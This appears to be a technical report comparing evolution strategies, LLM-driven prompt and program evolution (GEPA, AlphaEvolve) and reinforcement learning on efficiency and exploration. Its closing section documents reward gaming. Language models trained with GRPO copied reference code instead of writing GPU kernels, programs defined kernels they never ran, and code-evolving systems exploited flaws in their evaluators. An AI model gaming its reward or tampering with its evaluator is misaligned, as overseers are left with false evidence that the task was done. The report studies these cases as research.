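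The last step is exact because h = Wx, so the slope for the weight that connects input j to output i is gᵢxⱼ, where gᵢ is the slope for output i. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 3 and 1, and one output. If raising the output by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02, the slope for the output is 0.2, and this one measurement gives slopes of 0.6 and 0.2 for the two weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but Dust has to search only the 1,000 dimensions of its output. Policy gradients reduce the search in a similar way, since they also search over outputs.

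Dust also saves computation by treating each token as a member of the population. A text of several thousand tokens tests several thousand perturbations in one forward pass, without creating several thousand models. But the perturbations interfere with each other. Noise in one layer changes the loss that Dust uses to judge another layer, and attention layers carry information between tokens, so noise at one token can affect the loss at a later one. Dahal and colleagues limit this interference and use a different rule to assign credit in attention layers.

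The method suits pretraining because every token has its own loss. In RL, a response often receives one score at the end, so its tokens could not be used as separate tests in the same way. Dust's results are therefore weak evidence on whether ES or GRPO is better at raising a reward.

Dahal and colleagues estimate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient than a transformer version of EGGROLL when training on a million tokens or more. They extrapolated this ratio rather than measuring it, so it is sensitive to the slope of the fitted trend. As a made-up example, suppose EGGROLL must lower its loss by 0.4 to match Dust. If each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.1, EGGROLL needs 10,000 times as much computation, but if it lowers the loss by 0.13, EGGROLL needs only about 1,200 times as much. A very large gain is still plausible, because searching over a layer's outputs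 reduces the number of dimensions to search by a factor equal to the layer's number of inputs, which is often in the hundreds or thousands.

Dust needs a large population to approximate the true gradient closely, which takes substantially more computation than backpropagation. For a linear objective and a layer with 1,000 outputs, the cosine formula gives a similarity of about 0.03 between the estimated and true slopes at one token with one noise sample, and 0.71 with 1,000 samples. Backpropagation finds the exact slope with about as much computation as two forward passes. Dust doesn't need an accurate estimate at every token, because the slopes for the weights average over all tokens, but interference between perturbations adds further error.

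With enough computation, Dust matched backpropagation and in several settings reached a lower loss. The comparison depends on the optimiser. Q Labs, which developed Dust, reports in *Noise* (2026), its open contest for pretraining without a backward pass, that Dust matches backpropagation when both use plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, the usual choice for language models, Dust falls behind backpropagation but stays far ahead of EGGROLL. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so noise in Dust's gradient estimates may inflate that size and make the useful part of the step too small.

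Dahal and colleagues also found that a model with 243 million weights outperformed one 120 times smaller at most population sizes. This is evidence against the idea that the required population must grow in proportion to the number of weights. It does not by itself show that larger models are easier to search, because they usually reach a lower loss under backpropagation too. Dust's gradients continued to agree with those of backpropagation in training runs of up to a billion tokens, a small fraction of what large language models train on.

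## Evolving prompts and programs instead of weights

Evolutionary search over prompts or programs uses a language model to write the variations, because random changes are of little use. Swapping characters in a program, for example, almost always breaks it. The model receives earlier candidates, usually with their scores, and produces a new version. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this model the generator and the program that scores its proposals the evaluator.

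### How GEPA evolves a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, applied this idea to systems that call a language model several times. One such system searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds, searches again and then answers a question. Each call has its own prompt. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) improves the prompts as follows:

1. Score the original system on every validation example and put it in a pool of candidates.
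2. Pick a candidate from the pool and run it on three training examples, recording the inputs, reasoning and outputs of each call.
3. Collect a score and written feedback on each run, such as a compiler error or a list of the documents that the system failed to find.
4. Choose one prompt to change. Give it to a language model with the records and the feedback, and have the model diagnose what went wrong and write a new version.
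5. Run the changed system on the same three examples. If its score improves, test it on every validation example and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best average validation score.

In the Wikipedia system, the original prompt for the second search contained only an instruction to write a query based on the question and a summary. The evolved prompt added that the query should look for documents the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

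In step 2, GEPA picks from the candidates that are best, or tied for best, on at least one validation example, leaving out any that another candidate makes redundant. Suppose prompt A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, while prompt B solves 3 and 4. A has the better average, but B stays because nothing else solves example 4. GEPA picks candidates in proportion to the number of examples on which they are best, so it builds on A 60% of the time and on B 40%. Over four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

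### GEPA compared with GRPO

In the 2026 version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues compare GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require a system to find several Wikipedia documents, IFBench tests whether it follows precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether it can consult an outside model without leaking private information. The other two tasks are maths problems. GRPO used 24,000 scored runs on each task.

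| Task | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, but most of its average lead comes from the two document-search tasks. On LiveBench-Math, its lead is less than one problem out of roughly 123. On AIME-2025, GRPO got 9 more answers right out of 150.

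The paper's headline figure, that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO, counts only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompt on IFBench. By total budget, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer runs. Most of GEPA's runs tested candidates on the validation set, so a smaller validation set might reduce the number further.

The experiment favoured GEPA by giving it written feedback, while GRPO received only scores. GRPO also made little progress on HotpotQA and none on IFBench, which suggests it was a weak baseline. GRPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap on a version of HoVer when GRPO trained all the weights.

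### What a prompt cannot teach

Longer RL runs on the same model gave a different result. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a team that includes the lead author of *GEPA*, tested CodeIO, which asks a model to predict a program's output, and a hard version of HoVer:

| Method | CodeIO (%) | HoVer-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA prompt only | 30.2 | 10.1 |
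| RL only | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA prompt, then RL | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA and RL in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

RL gained more than twice as much as the evolved prompt on both tasks, but it used far more resources, including about 280,000 responses on CodeIO. Starting RL with the evolved prompt made almost no difference to the final result, so RL alone had apparently learned whatever the prompt contained.

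A prompt can supply facts about a task and tell the model which of its abilities to use, but it can't give the model a skill it lacks. Tiwari and colleagues saw this most clearly in mathematics, where they trained a model with both methods and then tested the weights and the prompt separately. Almost all the gain, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. They attribute this partly to the model's weakness at following instructions.

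Alternating GEPA with RL worked best. GEPA rewrote a set of prompts every six RL steps to suit the current weights. Counting GEPA's runs, the combination matched RL's best accuracy with 51% fewer responses on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and 16% fewer on mathematics.

### Overfitting to a small validation set

GEPA's final choice of prompt depends on validation scores, which are noisy when there are few examples. For AIME, it had 45 validation problems, so the score of a prompt with 30% accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. If 30 equally good prompts had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear about 14 points better than it was.

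Selection can also favour prompts that work well on the validation examples but not on the test set. On IFBench, prompts selected with a variant of GEPA that combines parts of different candidates scored 28.2% on the test set, compared with 36.9% for the original prompts. The test set contained kinds of instruction that were absent from the validation set, so the drop reflects that difference as well as noise.

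A large validation set can use up a small budget before the optimizer finds a better prompt. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that at 250 calls, 15 of 21 GEPA runs (71%) returned the starting prompt unchanged, compared with 5% at 1,000 calls. The HotpotQA experiment had 300 validation examples, so 250 calls would not have been enough to score the original system on all of them.

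### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

1. Draw a program to improve from a database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
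2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. Have a Gemini model write edits, each consisting of a passage of old code and its replacement.
4. Apply the edits and run the evaluator, which can start with cheap tests to eliminate weak programs early.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

The evolved program can be a search algorithm that looks for a solution, rather than the solution itself. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply matrices like this. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

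Open-source versions followed, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

All these systems depend on their evaluators. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems that a program can score, and a good scoring method may be hard to design. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring methods would guide it to valid solutions. Two other code-evolving systems, the AI CUDA Engineer and the Darwin Gödel Machine, exploited flaws in their evaluators.

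Evaluation can also be noisy and require a lot of compute. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search for better RL algorithms that scores each candidate by training an agent with it. On one robot task, the same evolved algorithm scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three random seeds. Fully evaluating 230 candidates would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, and repeating every test to average out the noise would multiply that figure.

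### Comparisons with RL at equal cost

Few experiments have compared evolved programs with RL on the same budget. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so on LunarLander, a simple game of landing a spacecraft, giving each method about a million steps of play. The best evolved program landed successfully 70% of the time and the RL algorithm PPO 60%, but PPO had the higher average reward, 214 against 144. Each candidate program played only ten episodes when it was scored. If the final success rates also came from ten episodes, the difference is a single landing. Evolving the program also took about 200 calls to GPT-4o, which the step count leaves out.

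*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) used RL to train the proposing model while it worked on a single open-ended problem. The method, TTT-Discover, stores earlier solutions and builds on the promising ones, as evolutionary search does, but it also updates the model's weights after every 512 attempts. One excellent solution is worth more here than a good average, so each attempt counts towards the update in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its reward. With β = 50, an attempt that scores 1.0 counts 148 times as much as one that scores 0.9.

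On a Paul Erdős problem about overlapping sets, where lower is better, the best human result was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve reached 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 for about $500. The two systems used different models, so this was not a comparison at equal cost. For a closer comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the same model and the same 25,600 attempts as TTT-Discover. But OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off at the model's length limit, which makes the comparison a poor test of evolutionary search.

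Other systems combine the two approaches similarly. According to *PACEvolve++* (2026), ThetaEvolve trains the proposing model with a GRPO-like objective. *CURIO* (2026) calls population search and policy learning complementary.

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) extended GEPA's method to whole robot-control programs made up of many files. A coding agent edits a program, runs it in a simulator and debugs it before submitting a new version. On seven simulated tasks, the final program succeeded in 70.0% of trials. The previous best system reached 68.3%, but it could call a language model up to 66 times per trial, whereas the evolved program never called one to write or correct code.

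Repeated selection mattered a great deal. A single session with the same coding agent cost $3.19 and produced a program that succeeded 30% of the time. The full search took 200 generations and cost $2,821. On a second benchmark, the evolved program succeeded in 45.0% of trials, compared with 12.8% for π0.5, a neural network trained on demonstrations. Elmaaroufi and colleagues did not train a network with RL on the same budget, so their results do not show whether evolutionary search or RL is more efficient.

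### Where the efficiency comes from

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, while written feedback can carry much more. For example, feedback that names one missing document out of five million carries about 22 bits and indicates what the next prompt should fix. GRPO would need many attempts to learn the same thing from scores.

Guo and colleagues tested whether richer feedback helps by comparing three ways of evolving programs, each with about 45 calls to the same model. The version that gave the model statistics on each landing, descriptions of failures and hints about the task averaged a reward of 66.6. The other two, which gave it much less information, averaged 9.1 and 6.2. Some of the improvement may have come from the human-written hints.

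Adding text to RL does not automatically make it more efficient, however. Tiwari and colleagues also gave a model reflections on its earlier attempts at a problem during RL. The model reached 37.9% on CodeIO and 18.0% on HoVer-hard, slightly below ordinary RL on both. The model wrote the reflections itself, so they may have added little new information.

The other source of efficiency is what the proposing model has already learned from gradient-based training about how programs work and what kinds of change tend to fix an error. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, used small models and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands. AlphaEvolve also evolves larger programs and gives its models more context, so the difference can't all be attributed to stronger models. But Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results kept improving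 as they gave it better models.

Evolution strategies (ES) have neither advantage, since random noise contains no knowledge of the task and evaluating each perturbed model yields only a total score. In the Countdown experiments by Qiu and colleagues, ES tried 15,000 perturbations per run. In GEPA's experiments on Qwen3 8B, a language model proposed between 17 and 90 new prompts per task. GEPA's success is therefore only weak evidence about whether randomly perturbing billions of weights is efficient.

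Some systems combine variation by a language model with numerical variation. *InterEvolve* (2026) evolves programs that define rewards for a humanoid robot. A language model selects the terms and stages of each program, and CMA-ES then tunes the numerical constants.

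## Exploration when the score misleads or is rarely earned

Training can reinforce a good output only after the model has produced one. If almost every attempt scores zero, the objective is sparse, and neither reinforcement learning (RL) nor evolutionary search has much to learn from. A deceptive objective rewards early progress towards a dead end, so a method that always raises the score gets stuck there. Both problems call for exploration, which means trying outputs other than those that currently look best. Advocates of evolution strategies (ES) often argue that adding noise to the weights explores better than taking random actions, as most RL methods do.

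### Noise in actions and noise in weights

A language model explores by sampling tokens, and a game-playing agent may occasionally press a random button. ES perturbs the model before an attempt begins and keeps that change fixed, so the model behaves consistently throughout.

Suppose a robot must choose left or right 20 times, and scores 1 if it goes right every time and 0 otherwise. If it chooses at random at each step, it succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million tries. Now suppose instead that the robot goes right whenever a single bias weight b is above zero. If each try starts with b = 0 and adds random noise to it once, b becomes positive in half of the tries. The robot then goes right all 20 times, so it needs two tries on average to succeed.

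Weight noise can even overcome a bad starting point. If b starts at −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, b becomes positive about once in 44 tries. A robot that instead chose randomly at each step, going right with probability sigmoid(−1), or 27%, would succeed about once in 255 billion tries.

The advantage disappears if the correct sequence mixes lefts and rights arbitrarily and a separate weight controls each choice. The noise must then give all 20 weights the correct sign, which again happens about once in a million tries. The advantage also matters much less if every correct choice earns a point, because RL can then learn the choices one at a time.

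In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in RL. They used DQN, an RL method that learns to predict the future score of each action, on a chain of states. The agent started near the left end, where it could collect a reward of 0.001, while the right end paid 1. When DQN explored by taking occasional random actions, it failed completely once the chain was moderately long. With noise added to its weights instead, it kept finding the larger reward. Plappert and colleagues point out that always going right is an extremely simple strategy, and that weight noise would probably work less well if the best action depended on the state.

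Their other results were mixed. On two control tasks with sparse rewards, only weight noise led to a successful policy. On a harder task, in which a swimming robot had to gather targets, every kind of noise failed with the RL method they used. Weight noise also failed on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must complete a long series of moves before scoring at all.

They also compared DQN, using weight noise, with the ES results published by Salimans and colleagues. DQN did better on 15 of 21 Atari games, using 40 million frames per game where ES used a billion. DQN reuses stored experience and ES does not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of backpropagation. But it shows that an RL method can explore with weight noise and still learn from far less data than ES.

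### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used a maze to show how badly an objective can mislead a search. They evolved small neural networks to steer a robot, assigning higher fitness the closer the robot finished to the goal. In the hard version of the maze, dead ends ran close to the goal. To reach the goal, the search had to pass through behaviours with much lower fitness than getting stuck in a dead end.

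Novelty search ignores fitness and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new in the maze. A robot's novelty is the average distance from its final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. If k is 3 and those positions are 2, 3 and 4 metres away, the novelty is 3. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another one that stops there gets almost no reward, so the search spreads to other parts of the maze.

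Lehman and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm throughout and changed only how it chose which networks to vary. The numbers of successful runs were:

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting networks for fitness did no better than selecting them at random. An evolutionary algorithm that pursues a deceptive objective therefore gets stuck like any other optimiser, and the success came from replacing the objective.

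The last row shows a weakness of novelty search. With two walls missing, robots could wander off into empty space, where reaching new places did not help them learn to navigate mazes. The results also depend on how behaviour is defined. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Using the final position gave the search a useful hint, since the goal is itself a position, but the hint did not have to be very precise. Novelty search still solved the maze reliably when the description contained 200 positions along the robot's route.

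Ignoring the score is wasteful if it contains some useful information. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines the score with a search for variety:

1. Divide the possible behaviours into cells, such as squares on the floor of a maze.
2. Pick a stored candidate at random, vary it and run the new version.
3. Find the cell that matches its behaviour. Store it there if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant.
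4. Repeat.

In MAP-Elites, candidates compete only with others that behave similarly, so a low-scoring candidate that behaves in a new way survives and may lead to something better. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits. When they damaged the robot, it tried gaits from the collection and, in less than two minutes, found one that worked. AlphaEvolve's database of programs also borrows from MAP-Elites.

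### Adding novelty to evolution strategies

Plain ES is a local method because it has no archive and tests only copies close to a single set of weights. Averaging over these copies smooths out narrow dips in the score, so ES can get past them, but it can't get past wide ones.

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated humanoid rewarded for the distance it walked forwards. They placed a three-sided enclosure a short way in front of it. In all ten runs, ES learned to walk into the enclosure and never found a way round. Conti and colleagues note that too much weight noise may produce policies that hardly function, so adding more is not a dependable remedy.

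They tried three ways of adding novelty, all of which replace the reward Rᵢ in the ES update with

wRᵢ + (1 − w)νᵢ

where νᵢ is the novelty of the perturbed policy and w sets the balance. The variants differ in their choice of w:

- **NS-ES** uses only novelty (w = 0).
- **NSR-ES** gives novelty and reward equal weight (w = 0.5), after converting both to ranks.
- **NSRA-ES** starts with reward alone (w = 1), lowers w when progress stalls, and raises it when the score improves again.

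Each variant trained five policies with a shared archive and usually chose the more novel ones to update. All three variants got past the enclosure. NSRA-ES earned the most reward, followed by NSR-ES. The experiment does not separate the effect of novelty from the effect of training several policies, because policies stuck in the enclosure made the others more likely to go elsewhere.

Without the enclosure, plain ES earned more reward than NS-ES and NSR-ES, and about as much as NSRA-ES. Even though NS-ES ignores the reward, it taught the humanoid to walk, because a humanoid that falls over can reach only a few places.

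Conti and colleagues then tested the variants on 12 Atari games and compared them with published results for RL. A3C+ is a policy-gradient method that gives extra reward for reaching rarely seen states. These are the median scores on five of the games:

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES | DQN | A3C+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 | 1,000 | 507 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 | 4,163 | 2,274 |
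| Q*bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 11,241 | 15,805 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 | 4,806 | 7,956 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 143 |

Seaquest has a deceptive objective because the player's submarine must surface for air, but surfacing means giving up points for a while. Plain ES learned to sink to the bottom and shoot fish until its air ran out. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs, and NSR-ES learned both to surface and to shoot well. NSRA-ES got stuck on the same strategy as ES because it lowered w too slowly. When Conti and colleagues let it adjust w every 10 updates instead of every 50, it performed as well as NSR-ES.

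NSRA-ES beat plain ES on eight of the 12 games, so the added exploration helped. Across all the methods compared, including a version of DQN with weight noise, an ES method had the highest score on six games and an RL method on the other six, so evolution had no general lead over RL. The ES methods used about 2 billion frames per game, ten times as many as the RL methods. Their novelty measure also used the console's memory, which records the position of every object in the game, although the policies saw only the screen.

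### Exploration methods in RL

The simplest exploration method in RL is an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the reward. This discourages the policy from settling on one action too early, but doesn't direct it towards anything new. In the example with 20 choices, an entropy bonus can at most keep the robot choosing left and right equally often, so the robot still succeeds about once in a million tries.

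Intrinsic rewards give exploration more direction by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which it may recognise by counting visits or by noticing that its predictions are poor. A typical bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. Suppose each right turn takes the robot one place further along a corridor and a left turn ends the attempt. The bonus rewards the robot for getting one place further than before, so it can learn the 20 choices one at a time. A3C+ uses a bonus of this kind, which explains how it scored on Montezuma's Revenge when every ES variant scored 0.

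Even with an exploration bonus, an agent may forget how to get back to a promising state, or fail on the way because it keeps acting at random. *Go-Explore* (2019) deals with both problems by keeping an archive of the states it has visited. It picks a promising state, returns there without exploring, and then tries new actions. Once it finds a high-scoring sequence of actions, it trains a policy by imitation to reproduce that sequence reliably.

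On Montezuma's Revenge, *Go-Explore* scored over 43,000 points without any human knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best. With such knowledge, it averaged over 650,000. It was also the first algorithm to score above zero on Pitfall, though only with human knowledge. The later paper *First return, then explore* (2020) showed that the method could substantially exceed the human record of 1.2 million on Montezuma's Revenge.

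The original method returned to a state by reloading a saved copy of the game, which is possible only in a simulator. A later version trained a policy to return to the state without reloading.

Go-Explore's archive is much like that of MAP-Elites, and Lehman and Stanley helped develop both novelty search and Go-Explore. Evolution's reputation for exploration owes much to such archives, but RL can use them too. Conti and colleagues expected novelty search to be fairly easy to combine with policy gradients. With language models, the RL method TTT-Discover already stores earlier solutions and builds on them.

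### Weight noise in language-model RL

GRPO needs responses that differ in score, so trainers often raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, doubling the temperature changes them to about 52%, 28% and 20%. The order stays the same, and unsuitable tokens become more likely along with promising ones. The harm grows with response length. If the chance that any given token ruins the response rises from 0.05% to 0.2%, the share of 2,000-token responses without such a token falls from 37% to 2%.

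In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) explored by adding noise to the model's weights instead. At each step, they generated responses with a noisy copy of the model and used them to update the original by GRPO. Because the copy and the original assign different probabilities to the same token, they multiplied each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of those probabilities, up to a fixed limit.

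Bai and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights and compared the result with the best of several sampling temperatures. Weight noise raised pass@256 from 72.7% to 81.6% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 99.9% to 100% on the easier AMC 2023 problems. They attribute the larger gain on AIME 2024 to longer responses, which averaged 1,978 tokens there and 738 on AMC 2023. But AMC 2023 left almost no room for improvement, and the gain on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three problems at pass@256 and only 0.6 percentage points at pass@64.

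Weight noise also made single answers slightly less reliable. On a model with 4 billion weights, it lowered average pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9% and raised pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5%. Adjusting the amount of noise during training gave a better balance between the two measures. On the larger model, that version beat ordinary GRPO at both pass@2 and pass@256.

Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, found gains in single-answer accuracy as well. Their best method, C3PO, learns how much noise to add to each weight. It splits the 16 responses to each prompt among four noisy copies of the model, so GRPO compares responses from different copies within one group. C3PO beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.1 points across six mathematics benchmarks on one 7-billion-weight model, and by 1.5 on another. An entropy bonus lowered accuracy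 on both models. Raising the temperature when entropy fell improved accuracy on one model and reduced it on the other.

Using a single perturbed model for the whole batch did slightly worse than GRPO on one of the two models and better on the other. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also report that using several perturbed models left fewer groups without a learning signal. The accuracy gains are small, and the reported standard errors of about half a point or less reflect variation between sampled answers, not between training runs.

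### The 0.5-billion-weight model on Countdown

The most striking evidence that ES explores better on language models came from the smallest model in the Countdown experiments. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues reported that ES raised its accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while PPO and GRPO never got it above 0.5%. They attributed the difference to exploration in weight space. The explanation was plausible, because a model that almost never solves a puzzle gives GRPO very little to reinforce. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being correct, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses, and 3% of groups of 30, contain a correct one.

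The 2026 version of their paper adds two runs with the RL library VERL, one of them using Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide the advantages by their standard deviation. Its results for this model are:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| PPO, older code | 0.3 |
| GRPO, older code, 8 responses per puzzle | 0.3 |
| GRPO, older code, 30 responses per puzzle | 0.5 |
| GRPO, VERL | 13.0 |
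| Dr. GRPO, VERL | 13.5 |
| ES | 14.4 |

With 2,000 test puzzles, the difference between 13.5% and 14.4% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 2025 result therefore no longer shows that RL cannot learn from such a weak starting point. Both VERL runs explored only by sampling tokens and achieved almost all of ES's improvement. The earlier failure must have come from the RL code or its settings, not from a general limit on exploring through actions.

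The reward may also have been less sparse than the accuracy suggests. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a correct answer in the required format earns 1.1 points, which implies that the format alone is worth 0.1. A model that could not yet solve the puzzles could still earn some reward for correct formatting, and either method could use that reward to improve the model.

ES still beat the new RL runs on the larger models, and the 2026 paper continues to attribute much of that advantage to weight-space exploration. But ES and GRPO also differ in credit assignment, response decoding and update size, so a higher final score alone doesn't show that exploration caused it. The experiments that add weight noise to GRPO are a more direct test, because they keep the policy gradient and change mainly the source of exploration. In those experiments, single-answer accuracy improved by a point or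 two at most, far less than the jump from 0.5% to 14.4%.

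## Documented cases of objective gaming under both methods

Exploration can also find ways to score well that the objective's author did not intend. Researchers have documented such gaming under both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning (RL), and most cases exploit one of three flaws. A mis-specified measure rewards something other than the intended task. A simulator bug lets a system score by doing something that should be impossible in the simulated world. Evaluator access lets a system interfere with the program that scores it. These flaws need different fixes. For example, improving the measure does not stop a system from deleting the file of correct answers used to score it.

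### Measures that reward the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, using their average speed over ten simulated seconds as the fitness measure. He hoped they would learn to move across the ground. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, he instead got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further.

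Tall creatures could score well by falling over. As a hypothetical example, when a 10-metre tower topples, its centre moves 5 metres sideways, which over ten seconds gives an average speed of half a metre per second without any walking. Sims changed the simulation to let each creature settle before the measurement began, so falling no longer raised its score.

A corrected measure can still be flawed. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the maximum height of the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as high, but when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were not jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and swung its foot into the air as it fell head first.

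The best-known early case from RL is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used it to illustrate a mis-specified reward. The agent was meant to finish the race as quickly as possible, but it earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards like these, which designers add to guide an agent towards a goal, can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based.

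A potential-based reward gives each position a value, such as the percentage of the course completed, and rewards the agent for changes in that value. Suppose a boat moves from 30% to 40% of the course and then circles back to 30%. It gains 10 points and then loses them, so its net reward is zero. If the boat instead gets 10 points for hitting each of three blocks on the circle, every lap adds 30 points. Circling was the best policy under the CoastRunners reward, so a stronger optimiser, whether evolutionary or gradient-based, would have been more likely to find it.

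GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, and the fitness of each candidate version is the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

RL training on code has run into the same problem. KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks, each of which asks for a GPU kernel that does the same job as a given piece of code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used GRPO to train language models on 180 of these tasks. An incorrect kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned

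S = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time / the kernel's running time)

Models trained by Baronio and colleagues learned to copy the PyTorch code instead of writing a kernel. A copy is correct and as fast as the original, so it receives a reward of 1.3. A genuine kernel that takes twice as long gets 0.8, and one with a small mistake gets nothing, so copying is safer for a model that writes kernels badly. One model with 7 billion parameters gamed the reward and failed to learn the task. The researchers switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters and added strict checks on the form of the code.

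*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks that appeared during RL training. Some programs defined a kernel and never ran it. Others ran one and ignored the result, or used it only to pass on an answer that the standard routine had already computed. A check that only looked for a kernel in the code would accept all of these programs.

### Bugs in simulators and games

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The fitness function rewarded stopping the aircraft with little stress on the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

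Feldt found no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs were applying forces too large for it to store, which made the stored force roll over to zero. The simulator therefore treated a violent stop as a perfectly gentle one. The episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

Evolution strategies (ES) found a bug in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a version of ES from the 1970s that tests 798 perturbed networks at each step and moves towards a weighted average of the best 50. The goal was to play through the levels, but fitness was measured by the game's points. One network learned to finish the first level in a way that stopped the game from moving on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the player collected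 nearly a million points by hopping about, apparently at random. The previous best score was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues.

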